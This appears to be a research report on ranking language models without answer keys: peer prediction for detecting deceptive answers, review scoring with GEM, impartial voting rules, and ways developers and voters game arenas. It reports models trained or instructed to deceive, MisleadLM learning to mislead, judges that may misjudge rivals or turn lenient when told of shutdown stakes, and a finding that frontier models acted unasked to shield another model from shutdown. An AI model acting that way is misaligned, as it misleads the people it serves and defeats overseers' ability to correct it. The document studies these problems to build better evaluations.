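The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine and law. All had known answers, which the researchers hid from the procedure and used only to measure accuracy. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words.

In one experiment, researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, using peer prediction scores from SmolLM, an expert with 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth of Llama's size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on scores from an ordinary judge worked less well, whether the judge was SmolLM or a model with 7 billion parameters.

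The result shows that a very weak model can provide a useful training signal. But the participants were four copies of Llama, and only one was instructed to deceive. Because the other three were honest, a score that only rewarded similarity to the majority would also have favored accurate answers.

### Detecting deception with a small expert

Qiu and colleagues next tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. In each test, all the participants were copies of one model, instructed either to answer honestly or to give a false but convincing answer. The models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion.

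An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it tended to improve as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. An honest witness makes a bigger difference to a weak juror, who can work out less of the case alone. For example, a source that raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 95% to 97% scores 0.02, while one that raises it from 50% to 80% scores 0.47.

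The effect of size was less regular in another test with one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% |

The 3B expert did worse than chance, but the 7B expert from the same family did almost as well as the smallest models. The 7B expert got its best result, 80.6%, with participants of only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result can't be due to the participants being much larger than the expert. The choice of expert matters, but size alone doesn't determine which expert will work.

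Instructions to lie may also produce unusually obvious lies. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Small experts again detected the deception better than large ones.

### Predicting which answers are correct

A ranking must distinguish good answers from mediocre ones, and the results for this are much weaker than for distinguishing honest answers from deliberate lies. Qiu and colleagues scored answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and correlated the scores with correctness.

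| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers scored slightly lower on average than wrong ones. The 7B judge, which gave each answer a mark out of ten, did better than peer prediction with any expert. An organizer who has a reasonably capable judge and no reason to suspect deception would probably do better with the judge.

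Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome, but this explains only a little. If half the answers are correct and the scores follow a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.80. Their explanation also can't account for a negative correlation.

The correlations were higher when the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area. Overall, the correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These averages also compare easy subjects with hard ones, so even the high figures don't measure how well the method ranks models on the same questions. A comparison of three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, provides more direct evidence. The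 larger models tended to score higher across the 85 areas.

One reason for poor results is that an honest answer can be wrong. Under the theorems, the scoring rewards participants for reporting what they believe, and several participants may believe the same falsehood. Suppose that five models answer a yes-or-no question, and four share a misconception. If the expert still assumes that any two models agree 80% of the time, the one correct model disagrees with everyone and scores −0.916 per target. Each of the others agrees with three models and disagrees with one, for an average of (3 × 0.470 − 0.916)/4, or 0.12. An expert that knew about the misconception could avoid this, but it would then have little need for the participants' answers.

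### When half the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive copies among four Llama participants. With Mistral 7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher once there were two. The deceptive copies were the same model with the same instructions, so one lie could help the expert predict another even though the copies hadn't agreed on a plan.

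SmolLM 360M did better as the expert. It still favored honest answers when half the participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three of the four were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. Honesty had the advantage overall in every mix. Participants can therefore have an incentive to be honest even when the ranking is wrong. Three deceptive copies might all rank above the honest one, yet each would score higher by switching to honesty.

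Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the method merely measures similarity to the majority. They combined three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so that neither side had a majority, and small experts still did better than large ones. But the theorems cover only participants who deviate alone, and the authors leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

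### Scoring reviews with GEM

Peer prediction suits some open-ended tasks better than others. It would give an original story a low score, much as BLEU and ROUGE do, because the story would do little to help predict what the other models wrote. An organizer could instead ask the models to review the same story and score their reviews, which should overlap more if the models have noticed real strengths and faults. The resulting ranking would measure how well the models review stories rather than how well they write them.

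Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, did this for reviews of research papers. Their measure, GEM, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and estimates the mutual information between a candidate's review x and another reviewer's review y:

$$\text{GEM}(x, y) = \ln P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) - \ln P(\hat{y})$$

The hats mark versions of the reviews that GPT-4o has reduced to short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes" followed by a point. Without this step, two reviews could predict each other merely because they share a style. Llama 3.1 8B then computes the probabilities. A variant, GEM-S, gives Llama the paper's abstract in both calculations, so that a reviewer gets no credit for repeating it.

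The accompanying theorem is narrower than the two about honesty. If one candidate's reviews are a noisier version of another's, the better candidate scores at least as high, apart from an error due to the language model's imperfect probabilities. The theorem doesn't establish how to rank two candidates who notice different faults.

On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, GEM's rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.43 and GEM-S's was 0.48. GPT-4o as an ordinary judge reached 0.54. The advantage of GEM lay in resisting tricks. The researchers altered reviews of 300 conference papers and measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations:

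| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Reword with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reword with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add empty sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

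The judge was more sensitive than GEM to missing sentences. But unlike GEM, it rated reviews invented by a model that had seen only the abstract above reviews by people who had the whole paper, and gave higher scores for empty sentences.

Some of this resistance depends on using GPT-4o to clean the reviews. When Llama 3.2 90B cleaned them instead, rewording reviews with Llama 3.1 raised their GEM scores by 0.12 standard deviations, and adding empty sentences raised them by 0.14. The correlation between GEM scores and the instructor's grades fell to 0.27.

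The researchers then ranked 20 models by their reviews. Claude 3 Opus came first under both GEM and GEM-S, and larger models in a family usually beat smaller ones. Less plausibly, GPT-3.5 scored 19.28 under GEM, above the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 17.28. GEM-S reversed their order, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had gained from repeating points already in the abstract.

GEM compared each model with human reviewers, a safeguard that peer evaluation lacks. GEM's designers warn that the measure might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if all the reviews came from GPT-4o. A pool with several related models has a milder version of this problem, because their shared errors make their reviews easier to predict from one another. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) uses no other participants. It scores a participant on its own repeated answers, after a critic judges which of them count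 as the same. The paper finds that the information these answers share can differ from the information they contain about the task.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by GEM's designers and others, covers seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It requires a good measure to agree with human ratings, to fall when a text loses information and not to rise when somebody manipulates the text, for example by changing "a reasonable approach" to "a groundbreaking contribution". Model judges agreed best with people but were vulnerable to manipulation. A new mutual-information measure, which compares texts statement by statement, was more robust than GEM. A measure passes the manipulation test if its score does not rise by a statistically significant amount, so passing is easier when the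 sample is small or the scores are noisy.

### Rewarding judges in Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reward judges without using a language model to estimate probabilities. One model answers questions, and three judges built on different models label each answer correct or incorrect. The method splits the questions into two batches and, for each pair of judges in each batch, counts the four possible combinations of labels in a two-by-two table. If the table's rows are (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc. A pair's reward is the product of its determinants from the two batches, and a judge's total reward is the sum of its pairs' rewards.

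Suppose that two judges agree on 80% of answers and that each batch has ten questions, with labels exactly in proportion. If both judges report honestly, the table for each batch has rows (4, 1) and (1, 4), so its determinant is 16 − 1 = 15 and the reward is 15 × 15 = 225. If one judge labels every answer "correct", a row of the table contains only zeros and the reward is zero. Two judges who both do this therefore get no reward, even though they always agree.

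If one judge reverses all its labels, the rows become (1, 4) and (4, 1), so the determinant in each batch is −15 and the product is again 225. A model that was the only one to reverse its verdicts lost 0.639 under the logarithmic score, but it loses nothing here. Chen and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, but their proof allows complete reversal to score equally well. They deal with this by starting the judges close to honest behavior and limiting how far they can move. Their theorem that the judges converge on a unique honest equilibrium can therefore hold only near that starting point.

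The determinant version of mutual information has a practical advantage for small samples. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), it can be estimated without bias from a finite number of reports, while ordinary mutual information cannot.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' labels are independent once the correct label is known. They justify this by noting that the models process the answers separately, but the models can still share many mistakes. Two judges that both label every confident answer as correct could earn a high reward even when those answers are wrong.

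The judges adjusted their labels over ten rounds, without any retraining of the models. Their majority vote was 87.0% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 70.7% accurate on the broader MMLU test. The best competing method reached 78.0% and 60.0%. The gain over the best judge working alone was smaller, since that judge had already reached 82.9% and 62.7%. On the advanced science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. All four tests in the experiments had answer keys, and the authors acknowledge that they limited the method to factual questions.

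### Models that never trained on the score

An equilibrium theorem describes participants that seek a high score and respond to one another's strategies. Most models in a ranking were trained for other goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that they answer honestly or that the honest ones will rank first.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, on theory alone, their evaluation should work only for models trained on its score. They think it may also work for existing models, because training an ordinary Llama model on the score hardly changed its accuracy. Perhaps such models already behave much as the score rewards. But accuracy would also have hardly changed if the model was already answering as well as it could. For a ranking of existing models, the measured results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

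The theorem matters more once developers train for the ranking. If an ordinary judge likes long answers, training for a high mark will produce padding. Under peer prediction, a developer whose rivals' models are honest would gain by making its own answers more informative, if the expert's probabilities are accurate. This doesn't protect against several developers' models changing in the same direction, whether by agreement or because they train on similar data. It also doesn't give a separate panel of judges any reason to vote sincerely.

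Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. The organizer should do this before relying on any scores, because replacing a 0.5B expert with a 7B one changed the scores' correlation with correctness from 0.19 to −0.16. An expert that works on mathematics may not work on reviews of short stories, so the organizer would first have to collect human grades for some reviews, as GEM's designers did with the instructor's grades.

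## When a judge gains by misjudging

In a peer round, every verdict on a rival can also change the judge's own rank. A judge may therefore have an incentive to misjudge, which is a different problem from being bad at judging.

A biased judge makes the same mistake however its verdict affects the ranking. Self-preference can be a bias of this kind, and so can the influence of seeing other opinions, which Guerra and colleagues measured in judges with no stake in the result. A strategic judge picks a verdict for its effect on the ranking and would pick a different one if the stakes changed.

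An organizer can measure a bias and subtract it, but a strategic judge can work around the correction. Suppose the organizer adjusts for each judge's average strictness. A judge that takes two points off its closest rival and adds two to the weakest model keeps its average unchanged, so the adjustment doesn't correct either score.

### Putting a rival last

Suppose three judges rank three models A, B, C and two judges rank them B, A, C. Under Borda count, A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets none, so A wins. If the two judges who prefer B put A last, even though they think A is better than C, A drops to 6 points while B keeps its 7, so B wins.

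These are the same ballots as in the earlier example of five judges and three stories, where two judges sincerely ranked A last. An organizer who sees only the ballots can't tell the two situations apart.

The same trick doesn't change the Kemeny–Young result here. Three of the five judges still rank A above both B and C, so the method still returns A, B, C. But judges can manipulate it in other cases. In the earlier seven-judge cycle, three judges rank the models A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B, and Kemeny–Young puts A first. The two judges who rank A last can change this by moving C ahead of B. C then beats each of its rivals by 4 to 3 and wins, which both judges prefer to a win for A.

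No sensible voting rule is safe from dishonest voting in every case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that pick a single winner from rankings without using chance. Their result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, assumes that voters may have any order of preference and that at least three candidates can win. Under these conditions, the only rule that never lets a voter get a preferred result by submitting a false ranking is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

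Borda count, Copeland's method, instant-runoff voting and Kemeny–Young can all be manipulated for this reason. The exceptions are of little use to an organizer, since a dictatorship amounts to a single judge, and a rule with only two possible winners can't rank a pool. Asking for marks out of ten instead of rankings doesn't help either, because Gibbard's broader version of the theorem covers other kinds of ballot.

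The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. A tactical judge also has to predict how the others will vote, and a wrong prediction may elect a model it ranks lower than the one an honest vote would have elected.

### What dropping self-scores leaves in place

Even when self-scores are excluded, a model can still give its rivals unfairly low scores. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agents-as-Peers* that the scores a model gives its competitors can affect its own rank.

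Suppose six models agree perfectly on the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and each ranks only the other five. If scores run from 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, A gets 4 × 5 = 20 points. B gets 4 from A and 3 from each of the other four, or 16. If B alone puts A last, A drops to 16 and the two tie for first place. B's own score hasn't changed, and removing self-votes can't prevent this manipulation because there are none.

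In the scheme of Gao and colleagues, each model also ranks its own answer. Under Borda count with six places, B could then move the gap between itself and A by six points by putting itself first and A last. Excluding self-votes limits B to four points, which reduces its influence over the result by a third.

The effect is similar with marks. In the five-model run of July 2026, each model had four peer judges, so one judge could have lowered another model's average by 0.25 points by taking one point off each of its answers. That is more than the 0.19 points that separated second place from fourth.

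Hiding the models' names makes it harder to single out one rival, but a tactical judge could still mark down the answers that look best, since these probably come from its strongest competitors. Keeping the judges' reports secret has limits too. The economist Hervé Moulin argues in *Impartial Peer Evaluation* that even an anonymous evaluator will consider how a report on someone else's work affects their own standing.

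People do misjudge their peers when they stand to gain from it. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) surveys contests in which the competitors choose the winner. It describes employees who gave lower grades to coworkers they were competing with for promotion. Entrepreneurs competing for loans favored friends and family in their reports. In laboratory experiments, participants sabotaged their peers whether the task was making art or labeling envelopes.

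### Rules that ignore a judge's stake

A rule is impartial if no participant's report can affect that participant's own result. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't exclude such rules, because it assumes that voters may care how every candidate does. Contestants who care only about their own result gain nothing by lying under an impartial rule.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies groups whose members endorse one another and must select a fixed number of winners. An impartial rule that doesn't use randomness can fail completely. Suppose that A and B endorse each other, nobody else endorses anyone, and the rule selects A as the only winner. If B withdraws its endorsement, B must still lose, because under an impartial rule a member's own endorsements can't affect whether it wins. B is then the only member with an endorsement, so the winner has none.

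Their remedy is to split the participants into two groups at random, count only endorsements between groups, and select the top scorers in each group. In their example with six participants and two places, the method selects a pair with four endorsements, while the best pair has five. Whatever the endorsements, the winners have on average at least a quarter of the largest possible number, and this guaranteed share rises as the number of places grows.

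When there is only one winner, a coin toss decides which group the winner comes from. If the pool contains a single endorsement, the endorser and the endorsed participant are in different groups about half the time, and the coin picks the endorsed participant's group half the time, which gives the figure of one quarter. *Optimal Impartial Selection* later raised the guarantee to half the endorsements received by the most-endorsed participant and showed that no impartial rule can do better.

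In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) instead let each participant nominate one other. They divide the participants into districts, and anyone nominated by a majority of their own district is a local winner. If there are several local winners, the prize goes to the one with the most nominations from participants who aren't local winners. If there are none, it goes to a default participant chosen in advance. The method needs at least seven participants, so it wouldn't work for six models.

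It can also give the prize to somebody with no nominations. Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial nomination rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a participant nominated by everyone else wins.

A leaderboard needs a full order, which is harder to produce impartially. *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018) proves that no impartial rule can always stay close to Borda count. Under any such rule, some set of ballots gives at least one of the n participants at most an even chance of landing within n/3 places of its Borda position. In the proof, all participants are tied until one participant's ballot is counted. Borda count then puts that participant first or last depending on how it ranked itself and the others, but an impartial rule can't let a participant's ballot affect that participant's own position.

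### Splitting six models into two groups

Kahng and colleagues describe a simple scheme that would work for six models:

1. Split the models at random into two groups of three.
2. Have each group rank the models in the other group, and combine its three rankings with a voting rule.
3. Interlace the two lists, with one group taking places 1, 3 and 5 and the other taking places 2, 4 and 6. Chance decides which group goes first.

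A model's vote affects only the order within the other group. Its own rank depends on the other group's votes and on chance, so a false vote can't raise it.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E, F and every judge sees it correctly. If the groups are {A, B, E} and {C, D, F}, and the first group takes the odd places, the result is A, C, B, D, E, F, with one pair reversed. If the second group takes the odd places, the result is C, A, D, B, F, E, with four pairs reversed.

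The 20 combinations of split and starting group are equally likely. Only one produces the correct order, and on average they reverse 2.4 of the 15 pairs, which gives a Kendall coefficient of 0.68. Even with perfect judges, the best model comes first only 50% of the time, the second-best 30%, the third-best 15% and the fourth-best 5%.

Using fewer judges is a smaller drawback than the interlacing. Three models judge each pair within a group, compared with four in an ordinary round. If each judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in both cases, provided that four judges break ties at random.

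An organizer who made a new split for every question, to average out the bad luck, would bring back the motive to misjudge. B's votes still wouldn't affect its own average place, but B could worsen A's whenever the two were in different groups, and so overtake A in the final table. Kahng and colleagues make the same point about dividing credit for a project, where participants who can't change their own share can still rise in the ranking by reducing somebody else's. The organizer therefore has to keep one split for the whole round and accept its errors, or have an outside judge merge the two lists.

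When the judges are honest, this scheme produces a worse ranking than an ordinary vote. In the example where one tactical judge, B, puts A last, Borda count produces a tie for first place but otherwise gets the order right. In a pool of six, protecting against tactical judging probably reduces accuracy more than a single tactical judge would. The loss should be smaller in larger pools. Kahng and colleagues simulated 8 to 40 participants and compared three impartial rules, including this one, with Kemeny–Young. They measured how many of the judges' pairwise preferences each ranking matched, and found that the impartial rules came close to the best possible figure as the pool grew.

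Another option for small pools is the impartial rule that Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) construct in *Impartial Rank Aggregation*. It works for five or more participants, involves no randomness, and returns the judges' order whenever all of them submit the same one. With six perfect judges, it would make no mistakes, but it uses only three of their rankings. Each of these three judges gets its place from the other two, and together they place the remaining models. Cembrano and colleagues also prove that no impartial rule can guarantee the stronger property that if every judge prefers A to B, then A finishes above B.

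No published ranking of language models appears to use an impartial rule. Margalit and colleagues call partition schemes a natural next step if developers train models to do well on peer leaderboards, but they didn't test one.

### How judges respond to stated stakes

A judge can be tactical only if it responds to the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges respond at all to information about those consequences, which they call stakes signaling. Three judges marked the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under each of four sets of instructions, for 18,240 judgments in all. The responses included safe answers, subtly harmful or flawed ones, refusals and openly harmful ones.

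One set of instructions mentioned no consequences. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. The table shows how often each judge marked borderline-harmful answers as unsafe on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content.

| Judge | No stated stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
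|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All three judges became more lenient under every framing. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell the most, from 33.1% to 23.3% under the promise of deployment, a difference of about 15 answers out of 150.

This pattern is hard to explain as deliberate strategy. A judge trying to beat the other model would have become harsher when scores mattered more. A judge concerned for the public should have been stricter before a model reached millions of users. A judge trying to protect the other model might have been lenient throughout, but then the threat of shutdown should have had the most effect, and for DeepSeek-R1 it had the least. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made the judges avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high,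 in which case the leniency would be a bias triggered by the wording of the instructions.

The effect is also less general than the headline figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 combinations of judge, framing, benchmark and kind of response as lenient, but they include combinations with no change. Their detailed tables show 46 shifts toward leniency, 16 toward strictness and 10 with no change. The average shift toward leniency was about 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench but only 0.5 on WildGuard, a set of adversarial prompts from real use. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, especially for DeepSeek-R1, whose settings allowed its answers to vary from run to run. A second run without stated stakes would show how much the judgments vary by chance.

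DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched that text for references to the stakes. They report none in 4,560 judgments, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning wouldn't reveal this bias. A count of zero seems surprisingly low, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a judge might well use in discussing a dangerous chemistry answer. The detailed tables for this judge also cover only about 3,460 of those judgments. The search may have missed some of the text, although a judge could certainly respond to its instructions without mentioning them.

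*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the leading models it tested took steps, without being asked, to protect another model from shutdown, which suggests that models sometimes act on another model's behalf.

### Defenses and their gaps

The easiest precaution is not to tell judges how their scores will be used. This removes the framing that Gupta and colleagues tested, but a model may still infer from the task that it is ranking its competitors.

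Using judges that don't compete removes their direct stake in the result. Auto-Arena removes only part of that stake, because its committee members compete in the same tournament. A judge ranked third gains when the model ranked second loses. Judges from outside the tournament may still come from a competitor's developer, and using them gives up the main attraction of peer evaluation, which is that the strongest models do the judging.

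Another possibility is to allow more than one winner by also rewarding participants who would have won with a different report, as Olckers and Walsh explain. Suppose an organizer declares a model a joint winner if any ballot it could have cast would have put it first or tied for first, with the other ballots unchanged. Whether a model passes this test doesn't depend on the ballot it submitted. In the example with six models, A and B would share first place whether or not B voted honestly. This rule produces more ties, and a model that wants to win alone may still try to keep others from sharing first place.

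Impartial rules protect only against participants who act alone. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that also withstands coalitions, even of only two members, can do little better than drawing lots. With six participants and one winner, no such rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than a fifth as many endorsements as the most endorsed participant. A random draw guarantees a sixth. Coalitions are a concern because one developer often enters several models. An organizer can put related models in the same group of a partition, where they can't affect one another's places. This doesn't prevent agreements between developers, which the organizer may not know about.

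An impartial rule also gives a judge no reason to judge well. As Olckers and Walsh point out, a participant that cares only about its own result does equally well whether its report is honest, careless or random.

Audits can give judges a reason to mark honestly. In one scheme for student grading that Olckers and Walsh describe, the instructor grades a few assignments and then gives them to all the students to grade, without revealing which ones they are. An organizer could do the same with answers that people have already marked. The organizer could also compare each judge's marks for its closest rivals with its marks for distant ones. A strict judge lowers both by about the same amount, while a tactical judge mainly lowers the marks of rivals that threaten its own place. But an honest judge may also give a close rival low marks because of its style, and short stories have no correct mark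 to check this against.

The remaining option is to reward judges for good reports. Peer prediction can do this without rewarding mere agreement, but it is still vulnerable to collusion. Any reward must also outweigh what the judge would gain in the ranking by misjudging, and it can influence a language model only through training or instructions. Stating the reward in the instructions would be a form of stakes signaling, so the organizer would have to check that it didn't shift the verdicts in unintended ways.

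## When developers and voters game the ranking

In most arenas, members of the public judge the answers, which avoids the incentive problem of models judging their rivals. But developers still choose which models to enter and how many, and anyone can write a prompt and vote. Developers and voters can therefore raise a model's rank without improving the model.

### Entering the same model twice

If three developers each enter one model and the models are equally good, each has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, because luck decides the order when the number of votes is finite. If one developer enters two copies of its model under different names, it has two of the four entries and finishes first half the time. If one of n developers enters k copies and the others enter one model each, its chance of finishing first is k/(k + n − 1), so ten copies against two rivals would win 83% of the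 time.

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze when developers benefit from such copying. They assume, in the arena's favor, that voters share the same preferences, that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that every pair of models gets the same number of votes. A developer gains from having the top model on either the overall leaderboard or a narrower one, such as the leaderboard for open-weight or cheap models.

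Hays and colleagues identify two effects of submitting an extra copy of a model. The first, which they call the lottery-ticket effect, is that the developer gets another random draw of votes. If chance errors in a rating have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two copies will score 5.6 points above the model's true rating on average, and the best of five will score 11.6 points above it. The second, the new-competitor effect, is that the copy also competes against all the other models, which shifts their fitted ratings. This can help or hurt the developer, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and votes. They prove that, in a large enough arena, another copy benefits the developer whenever the model has a real chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about and isn't already sure to win.

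To estimate the gains, they took Arena's published ratings from January 1, 2026 as the true ones and simulated new votes. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Models in a tight cluster gained most, because a few points moved them past several others. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

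### Making developers rank their own models

An arena could try to detect copies, but a developer can disguise one by changing it slightly. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't need to know which models are copies. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the arena fits Bradley–Terry ratings as usual. It then lowers each model's rating to the lowest one found among that model and those its developer ranked above it:

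$$\check{\xi}_j = \min\{\hat{\xi}_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

If a developer ranks its models P, Q and R, in that order, and they score 1300, 1280 and 1310, P and Q keep their scores and R drops to 1280.

A developer with two copies must choose which to name first before it knows which will score higher by chance. If the first-named copy scores 1290 and the other 1310, both get 1290. If the first scores 1310 and the other 1290, both keep their scores. The developer's best rating is therefore always that of the first-named copy, so the second copy doesn't improve its chance of winning. In the example with three equal developers, the one with two copies again wins a third of the time.

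Some machine learning conferences have used a similar idea, in which authors rank their own papers and the organizers average any scores that contradict the ranking. Averaging would remove only half the advantage here. With an error of 10 points, the better of two copies would still score 2.8 points too high on average, because the higher score would stand whenever it agreed with the developer's ranking and would be averaged with the lower one only when it didn't.

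The rule doesn't remove the new-competitor effect, and the size of that effect determines the strength of the guarantee. With m models and s votes per pair, adding one model changes the probability of a given outcome among the others by at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where C is a constant and C_m may depend on the number of models. (The bound covers a broad class of outcomes, including a given model coming first.) Hays and colleagues summarize the possible gain from copying as being of order 1/√s, which would mean that four times as many votes halve it. But more votes don't shrink the first term, and the theorem itself requires both many models and many votes. It gives no figures for how many, so it offers little assurance for a pool of six. In the simulations, copying brought almost no gain on average under You-Rank-We-Rank, although some models in crowded parts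 of the ranking still rose by up to about two places.

If developers rank their own models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in any rating. In the simulations, it often brought the whole ranking closer to the true one by tens of swaps of adjacent models. The correction still helped when developers' rankings were moderately wrong, and stopped helping only when their mistakes amounted to roughly as many swaps as there were models.

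However, a developer may have a reason to misreport the order of its models. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly worse open-weight one, and only the open-weight model can win a leaderboard. If the developer ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open one's score, so it does better to rank the open one first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard. This makes honesty optimal for a developer without copies, but two models may then appear in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version uses the developer's ranking only where the models' error ranges overlap, so a wrong ranking has less influence as votes accumulate.

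The analysis also assumes that all models enter at once. In a live arena, a developer could enter one copy, see how it scores, add another that it ranks above the first, and repeat this until a copy scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open.

### When copies don't look like copies

Equilibrium ratings do not solve this problem, because their guarantee of clone invariance covers only copies with identical results in the payoff table. If two copies each face an equal opponent 30 times, one may well win 17 times and the other 13. The calculation then treats them as different models, and the luckier one can receive all the weight if it appears to beat every rival. Clone invariance removes the distortion that copies cause even with unlimited votes, but not the lottery-ticket effect, which exists only because votes are limited. An arena that adopted equilibrium ratings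 would still need more votes or something like You-Rank-We-Rank.

### Why votes on other models matter

A developer's supporters can also try to raise its model through their votes, including votes on pairs in which the model doesn't appear. These matter because Bradley–Terry ratings are closely related to Borda count. At the best-fitting ratings, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually recorded. With s votes on every pair,

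$$\text{wins}_j = s\sum_{k \neq j} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{\xi}_k - \hat{\xi}_j}}$$

A model with a higher rating has more predicted wins, so sorting by rating gives the same order as sorting by total wins, which is Borda count. The table shows an invented arena with 100 votes on each pair of models.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 48 | 60 | 108 |
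| B | 52 | – | 58 | 110 |
| C | 40 | 42 | – | 82 |

B leads A by two wins. If three voters who prefer B to C vote for C instead, B drops to 107 wins and A comes first, even though no vote involving A has changed and B still beats A head to head.

Adding models can have the same effect. A does slightly better against C than B does, so each added copy of C that gets the same results gives A 60 more wins and B 58. After two copies are added, A leads 228 to 226.

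Honest votes can also reverse the order if they come from a skewed set of prompts. Suppose each pair of models gets 20 more votes on a kind of prompt that suits A. A wins 80% of its new comparisons, and B and C split the ones between them evenly. A gains 32 wins and B gains 14, so A now leads B by 140 wins to 124.

The ranking matches Borda count exactly only when every pair of models gets the same number of votes, which doesn't happen in real arenas. But a loss to any opponent still lowers a model's fitted rating, so the same weaknesses remain.

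### How far a ranking can move

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to measure all three effects, which they call strategic voting, strategic nomination and strategic prompting. For each model, they searched for the additions that raised its rank the most, up to a limit of 10,000 votes or ten copies of another model.

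| Manipulation | Largest rise in places |
|---|---|
| Strategic votes, recalculating the ratings for each vote | 20 |
| Strategic votes, using a simple rule | 15 |
| Added copies of another model | 15 |
| Chosen prompts | 15 |
| Added copies and chosen prompts together | 45 |

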